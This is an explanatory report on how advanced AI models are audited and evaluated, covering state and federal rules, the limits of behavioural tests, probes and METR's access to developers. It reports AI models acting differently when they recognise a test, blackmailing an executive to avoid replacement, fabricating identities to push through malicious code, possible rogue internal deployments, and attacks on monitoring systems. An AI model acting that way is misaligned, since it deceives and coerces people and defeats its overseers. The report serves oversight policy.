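Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of large developers. The audit requirement starts a year after the state's other duties, so a company's compliance with its own framework will go unchecked for at least a year unless someone else checks it sooner. Auditors could probably check compliance today by reading records and interviewing staff, but they could not yet reach the two highest levels of assurance that Brundage and colleagues describe.

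### Two federal proposals

Congress has not passed a comparable law. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would make the government the evaluator. Developers could not release an advanced system without taking part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy, and violators would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The department would have 90 days to set up the programme, which looks very optimistic given that the federal programme for voting machines took more than six years to certify its first system.

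In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that the bill would not require evaluators to have a licence, and that safety advocates called it weaker than legislation already before Congress. Without a licensing requirement, more evaluators could start work quickly, but bad ones would be harder to exclude, and even accredited voting-machine laboratories did uneven work.

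Under Anthropic's draft, the government could block a model only by proving to a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could not withhold approval until they were satisfied, as Frances Kelsey did with thalidomide. They would need strong evidence first, so the power would be of little use without good evaluators.

### Scoring the audit gap

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, tried to measure how far such rules run ahead of the checkers. They examined 21 laws, voluntary codes and other documents on AI, and placed each on a five-step scale of access:

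1. **Behavioural:** the checker sends the model questions and sees its answers.
2. **Outside-the-box:** the checker reads documents about how the developer built and tested the model.
3. **Grey-box:** the checker sees some of the model's internal activity, usually under a confidentiality agreement.
4. **White-box:** the checker gets the model's parameters, its training data and details of the training process.
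5. **State-embedded:** officials use legal powers to inspect from a privileged position, as in China.

Each document's *audit gap* is the difference between the access presumed by the evidence it accepts and the highest access that four established evaluators, including Britain's AI Security Institute, routinely had under voluntary agreements in 2024 and 2025. A document was coded green if the evaluators had enough access, amber if special arrangements could close the gap, and red if closing it would take access that evaluators do not have at any scale.

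In their full table, 16 documents are amber and three are red. Only Singapore's testing scheme, AI Verify, is partly green, and a United Nations resolution has no colour. The EU's rules for the most capable general-purpose models are amber, but its rules for high-risk systems and California's law are red.

The California result shows a problem with the method. Seth and Sankarapu give California's law and the EU's general-purpose rules the same access code, behavioural tests plus documents, but different colours. Under their written rule, California's gap should be small, because some evaluators already receive documents as well as access to the model. They coded it red because behavioural tests and documents cannot establish what they think the law presumes, such as the absence of hidden objectives. More access to the same kinds of evidence would not close this gap between the evidence and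 the claim.

There are other reasons to treat the paper's findings with caution. It checks only four of its 21 documents against the original legal text, and its discussion mentions four red rows although the table has three. It says California's law contains no civil penalties, but the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Its comparison counts only voluntary access to models, so it leaves out the AI Office's legal right to examine them. Both authors work at Lexsi Labs, which researches ways to examine the internals of AI models and might benefit if laws called for that.

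Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that their coding involved judgement, and they tested other codings for five disputed rows. Almost every document still had some gap under those codings. The exact colours deserve little weight, but the distinction between evidence and claims is useful regardless of them.

### What a clean test can prove

Behavioural tests are good at showing that a model can do something. Since 2 December 2026 the AI Act has banned apps that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers apps designed for this, and others that can be made to do it repeatedly because they lack reasonable safeguards. If an inspector tries an app several times and it produces such images each time, the inspector has strong evidence of a breach.

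Showing that a model lacks a property is much harder, particularly if the model behaves differently during tests. A model with a hidden objective that never shows in a test produces the same test results as a model without one. Similarly, software in Volkswagen's diesel cars recognised laboratory emissions tests and reduced pollution until the test was over.

Suppose officials think there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a hidden objective. They run 300 independent tests and see nothing wrong. How much they have learned depends on how often the objective, if it exists, would show up in a test:

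| If the objective exists, it shows up in | Chance that it exists after 300 clean tests |
|---|---|
| 1 test in 100 | 0.5% |
| 1 test in 1,000 | 7.6% |
| No tests | 10% |

In the first row, a model with the objective would pass all 300 tests only about 5 per cent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰), so a clean record is reassuring. In the last row, such a model would always pass, so officials would learn nothing from a clean record even if they ran 300,000 more tests.

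Seth and Sankarapu's argument is conclusive only for the last row. In the second row, 3,000 clean tests would bring the chance down to about 0.5 per cent, so a model that hides the objective imperfectly takes many tests to check, but testing it is still worthwhile. More realistic tests could also move a model up the table. Researchers exposed Volkswagen this way, by measuring its cars' emissions on the road. But officials cannot tell from the clean record itself which row they are in.

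Some models behave differently when a situation looks like a test. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 access to a fictional company's email, which showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the model. The model blackmailed the executive in 55 per cent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, but in only 6.5 per cent of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. The experiment also supports the use of behavioural tests, because it was itself such a test and it revealed the blackmail.

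### Does looking inside help?

Even if a model's behaviour can mislead testers, they might still detect the deception from its internal activity. One method is a *linear probe*, a simple statistical classifier trained to recognise a pattern in that activity, such as one that accompanies a lie. Seth and Sankarapu cite *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), in which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues detected between 95 and 99 per cent of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of ordinary ones.

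These results are good, but harder for a regulator to use than they sound. If one answer in 1,000 is deceptive, a probe run on 100,000 answers will catch about 97 of the 100 deceptive ones and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in ten would be genuine. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues judged the probes too weak to be a robust defence.

In an experiment closer to an audit, Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, 2025). The three teams that could study the model's internals succeeded, and the fourth, which could not, failed. But the successful teams also had the training data, so the experiment does not show how much access to the internals helped.

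However, a probe can work reliably without capturing what drives the model's behaviour. Google DeepMind's researchers gave lower priority to a more ambitious method, which tries to break a model's activity into meaningful features, after simple probes did better on practical tasks.

Seth and Sankarapu accept that these methods cannot yet close the gap and propose a voluntary trial. A developer would make a specific claim about its model and support it with three kinds of internal evidence. A verifier would then try to reproduce the results on secure hardware that keeps the model's parameters secret. They think part of this is feasible now for models with up to about 70 billion parameters, but not for models several times larger.

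Their example is the claim that a model reliably refuses to help make biological weapons. The trial would be useful for testing that claim, but behavioural tests can already show a good deal about refusals. Testing whether internal evidence can establish that a model has no hidden objective would require a different kind of claim.

### What early duties can still achieve

Seth and Sankarapu concede that part of the audit gap may be deliberate. Many of these laws require companies to follow processes such as assessing risks, keeping records and reporting incidents. Regulators in other fields also rely on such duties when they cannot verify the result. On this view, California's law can be worth having even without proof that a model is safe.

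A published framework gives the attorney general something specific to compare with what the company did. Records made before an accident help investigators afterwards, and a company that has to write down its risk assessment may notice a problem while doing so. Requirements also create demand for people who can check compliance. Illinois's audit rule gives accounting firms and AI evaluators a reason to hire staff now for work that starts in 2028, much as the FDA made trials routine by requiring them.

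Records help only if they are accurate. Marino and Lane point out in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) that AI products often depend on data and components from outside suppliers. Verifying a supplier's information without direct access to what it describes is an open research problem.

Officials may also get used to weak evidence. Seth and Sankarapu expect that once one law accepts behavioural tests as evidence of safety, later laws will probably do the same, because the tests are quick and companies already know how to run them. They do not claim to have proved this. Drug regulation gives it some support, because the animal tests that became standard after 1962 could have missed the harm from thalidomide.

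Legislators can reduce this risk by asking for claims that the available tests can support. Singapore's AI Verify earned its partial green by focusing on measurable properties, such as bias and robustness to particular inputs. A law on advanced models could similarly require a developer to report which dangerous behaviours it tested for, how it tested for them, and how often the model appeared to recognise that it was being tested. An auditor with the test records could check these claims now, without certifying that the model has no hidden objectives.

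## AI evaluators that work without legal powers

Europe's AI Office can legally demand a developer's test records, but much of the skill in testing advanced AI models belongs to bodies without that power. These *evaluators*, some government agencies and some private, work outside a developer's product teams and test its models for dangerous abilities and other risks. They depend on companies agreeing to give them access.

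### Britain's AI Security Institute

In 2023 the British government gave £100 million to a taskforce on advanced AI. That November, at an international summit at Bletchley Park, it turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, which it renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. By 2025 the institute, part of the science and technology ministry, had an annual budget of about £66 million and more than 100 technical staff.

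Leading developers agreed at the summit that governments should help test new models before release, but the agreement was not binding. Politico reported in April 2024 that only Google DeepMind had allowed anything close to such testing. Access improved later that year, when the institute and its American counterpart tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1 before release.

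The institute's first results, in May 2024, covered five unnamed models, all of which gave harmful answers after fairly simple attacks. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 drew on tests of more than 30 models. The testers found a *universal jailbreak* for every system they attacked, meaning a method that gets past a model's safeguards on many kinds of harmful request. But finding one took about ten minutes on one model and more than seven hours on another released six months later. The institute gives away its testing software, Inspect, so that other evaluators can run similar tests.

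These results are good evidence of skill, since the testers could measure how much a safeguard had improved as well as defeat it.

Testing also carries risks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) mentions a British institute's test of Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic, the model invented identities to pressure a real programmer into approving malicious code. The institute said its investigations had found no evidence of real-world harm.

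The institute has no statutory right to see a model before release and cannot order a developer to delay one. If a company stopped cooperating, the institute could still test the company's products as an ordinary customer, but only once they were public, and it would learn little about models used only inside the company. Britain therefore developed the ability to evaluate models before the legal power to require access. The nuclear-test scientists also developed their skill first, but they could monitor a country without its permission.

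### The American centre

The United States set up its own AI Safety Institute within NIST at about the same time. The Trump administration renamed it in 2025 and again in 2026, when it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The latest name probably follows from a 29 September order, announced in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence".

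CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In April a new director lost the job within days of starting. His successor resigned a few months later, and the head of NIST is now acting director. In August Congress began asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed.

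The centre is still doing some work. On 28 October, Scale AI published DualChem, a chemistry test developed with CAISSI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes 600 questions, which Scale keeps private, about knowledge that could be used for good or harm. Scale tested about 30 models, and the best answered roughly 67 per cent of the questions correctly. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous.

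In October The Information reported that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House. They would report to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Two former officials later told the Associated Press that the administration had asked CAISSI officials to report informally to a White House office.

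Critics fear that political staff will soften or suppress findings that embarrass the AI industry. Supporters think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. A White House official told The Information that coordination with the Commerce Department, the centre's parent, had been poor. That is a reasonable argument for the move, because test results can't change decisions if no senior official reads them.

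The critics' worry is hard to test while the centre publishes nothing. The reports stopped before the October plan, so the plan did not cause the stoppage. But the commerce secretary had already invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help run the centre about six months earlier. If the centre resumed publishing and included some unwelcome results, that would be good evidence for the supporters.

Its access to models also depends on developers' agreement. Under earlier arrangements, Anthropic and OpenAI let NIST test major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not provide for public reporting or include other leading developers. If a company stopped cooperating now, the public might not find out.

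### Classified tests and a 30-day window

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave the NSA and other agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of AI models' cyber abilities and design a voluntary scheme for access. Under the order, the NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials, which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models".

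A participating developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early to help protect important services. The order states that nothing in this part authorises mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

The NSA has long experience of breaking into computers, so this is probably the most skilled of the American arrangements, at least for cyberattacks. The order's tests do not cover other dangers, such as help with chemical weapons. The Congressional Research Service warns that a developer might decline to take part, or that 30 days might be too short to find the risks. The order provides no new money.

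The government may have more influence than the word "voluntary" suggests. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities. A developer that fears similar treatment has a reason to cooperate.

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges which models meet it, so no qualified outsider could catch a mistake. She also objects that the order gives no criteria for choosing trusted partners. She proposes that federally funded research centres, such as the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Lincoln Laboratory, serve as outside assessors and that NIST publish the criteria. Government officials would still make the final decision.

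NIST approved the NSA's random-number generator, which probably had a back door, and this supports her first objection. The NSA might want to use a powerful new hacking model as well as assess it. Liu's assessors would be independent of the AI companies but less independent of the NSA, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, sponsors several of them. They would find it easier to catch honest errors than to resist pressure from their sponsor.

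### Evaluators inside the companies

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has worked with developers under several kinds of agreement. It takes no payment from Anthropic for assessing the company's AI research, although Anthropic has let it use its models for free. METR is well funded for this field. Its *Updates* records about $71 million in commitments raised in six months, seven times what CAISSI gets in a year.

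METR has fairly little time and evidence in its ordinary pre-release tests. It had ten business days of access to Claude Mythos 5.1, and relied mainly on Anthropic's own benchmark scores, answers to a questionnaire and an interview (METR, 2026). Anthropic could also edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

METR got more access in a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. It could test their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments" (groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission), but could not have made them very hard to stop.

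In October Anthropic went further and gave six METR employees company equipment, workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements for four outside organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

| Arrangement in 2026 | Scope | Publication and redaction |
|---|---|---|
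| Mythos 5.1 test | One model before release | Anthropic could edit the summary, and METR approved the result |
| Four-company pilot | Risks from AI agents used inside the companies | METR controlled the report, but companies could redact private information or leave silently |
| Six METR staff at Anthropic | Internal systems, with access similar to an employee's | Anthropic cannot veto reports but can require narrow redactions |
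| Four assessors at OpenAI | Agreed separately with each organisation | They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

Companies could leave the pilot without outsiders knowing, which could seriously mislead readers of the public report. Suppose ten companies join, three receive alarming private reports, and those three leave. The public report would cover the other seven and contain nothing alarming. The four companies that METR named stayed to the end, but outsiders could not have known if a fifth had left.

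METR admits that its need for good relations with companies affected smaller decisions too. It objected to redactions only when they seemed important, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither firmly supported nor very relevant. A company can exercise real authority in these ways without threatening anyone.

METR publishes criticism of the AI companies it evaluates. In May, METR (2026) found that part of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a weak staff survey. In October, METR described vulnerabilities in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents. A METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, had found them in three weeks of attacks on the system. OpenAI said it had fixed the ones that affected systems in use. Bot Mutiny notes that METR had not verified the fixes, and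 METR had no power to insist on a second visit.

Anthropic compared METR's six staff to the examiners whom American regulators station inside large banks. Their daily access may be similar, but a bank cannot make its examiners leave. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, stressed that besides access, evaluators need expertise and tests that others can repeat.

### A verdict without most of its evidence

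METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research is a good test of what invited evaluators can do. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what it saw, including the computing power used in each part of training and forecasts for a future model.

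METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

The public can check only part of this. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's main capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. A reader who saw only these numbers could reasonably doubt that the pace had doubled.

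METR had stronger evidence than it could publish. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. That is a serious reason if rapid progress is the danger, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial secrets, and outsiders cannot tell which reason led to each one.

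The verdict here is public, unlike the one redacted from the F-35 test report, and METR listed the kinds of evidence it could not describe. That is much better than leaving the omissions unexplained, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement. According to Bot Mutiny, one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the work.

METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, but Anthropic withdrew access to this subject partway through, before METR had reached a conclusion. METR could disclose this but not reverse it. It also acknowledged that it might lose access in future if it criticised redactions.

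The public still learned something from inside access that it would not otherwise have known. In August Anthropic had announced in a risk report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version of the report gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. Anthropic's public statement was defensible, but it suggested a wider margin below two.

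In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR thought it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Five days later, Anthropic declared in a securities filing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it had based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. METR may have influenced the timing, but the filing does not establish that.

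Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the evidence. A subpoena would supply the legal power that METR lacks, but Congress would still need METR or a similar organization to interpret the material. Even researchers at METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret much of the redacted evidence.

### Grading the audits

A reader who sees the words "independently evaluated" cannot tell whether the evaluator spent ten days with a model or eleven weeks inside a company. Labelling evaluations with Brundage and colleagues' four levels of assurance would show readers the difference. The levels range from largely trusting the company to ruling out significant deception.

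According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026), auditors at the second level and above would have deep access for months. They would examine how the company governs itself, manages risks and protects its systems, and could interview staff to check whether it followed its written procedures.

METR's test of Mythos 5.1 looks like a first-level assessment. Its study of Anthropic was closer to the second level in length and access, but it covered one main question and did not examine the company's security or management as a whole. The arrangement would not have reliably exposed a company that falsified its internal data.

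Grades that expired after a year could also make a withdrawal harder to hide, because a company that stopped admitting auditors would visibly lose its grade. A law such as Illinois's audit requirement could then specify a level that auditors know how to reach. Requiring either of the top two levels today would repeat the mistake of demanding a check that nobody can perform.

Bodkin and colleagues want auditors to examine people as well as models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75 per cent of their new code, so a developer's own staff may not understand everything they approve. An auditor would choose a piece of research and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI help. If they could not, work on it would stop until they could. The auditor could enforce this only if the company had agreed in advance or a law required it.

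### Licensed private verifiers

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar who co-wrote that paper, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued in 2026 that governments should give private evaluators legal backing by licensing them to regulate AI developers. The government would set the required results, such as a maximum rate of serious errors. Each developer would have to hire a licensed verifier, and the verifiers would compete to find better ways of checking. The government would supervise the verifiers and could revoke their licences.

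Under this plan, a developer could change verifiers but would need to have one, so it could no longer end all outside checking by cancelling an agreement. Governments could also use the expertise that already exists at organisations like METR, which can raise money and hire faster than CAISI has. By contrast, the draft bill that Clark's own company circulated in Congress would not have required evaluators to hold a licence.

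The main danger is that developers will choose lenient verifiers, as some voting machine makers may have done with their laboratories. Huawei's British centre stayed critical of the company that paid for it, but Huawei could not replace it with a more lenient one.

Licensing private verifiers works best when the government can measure results. With thousands of self-driving cars on the road, officials could compare accident rates and revoke the license of a verifier whose clients' cars crashed too often. With catastrophic AI risks, officials cannot wait for accidents to show which verifier was careless, so they would have to repeat some of the audits themselves.

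Checking verifiers by repeating a sample of their audits is hard with so few developers. Suppose verifiers audit five companies a year, one audit each year is badly wrong, and officials give each audit a 10 per cent chance of a repeat. Even if every repeat exposed the error, officials would have a 59 per cent chance (0.9⁵) of missing every bad audit for five years. They could repeat all five audits each year, but they would then need most of the skill they had hoped to get from the verifiers. Britain's institute could probably do much of that work if the law gave it access. CAISI, with $10 million a year and no permanent director, probably could not.
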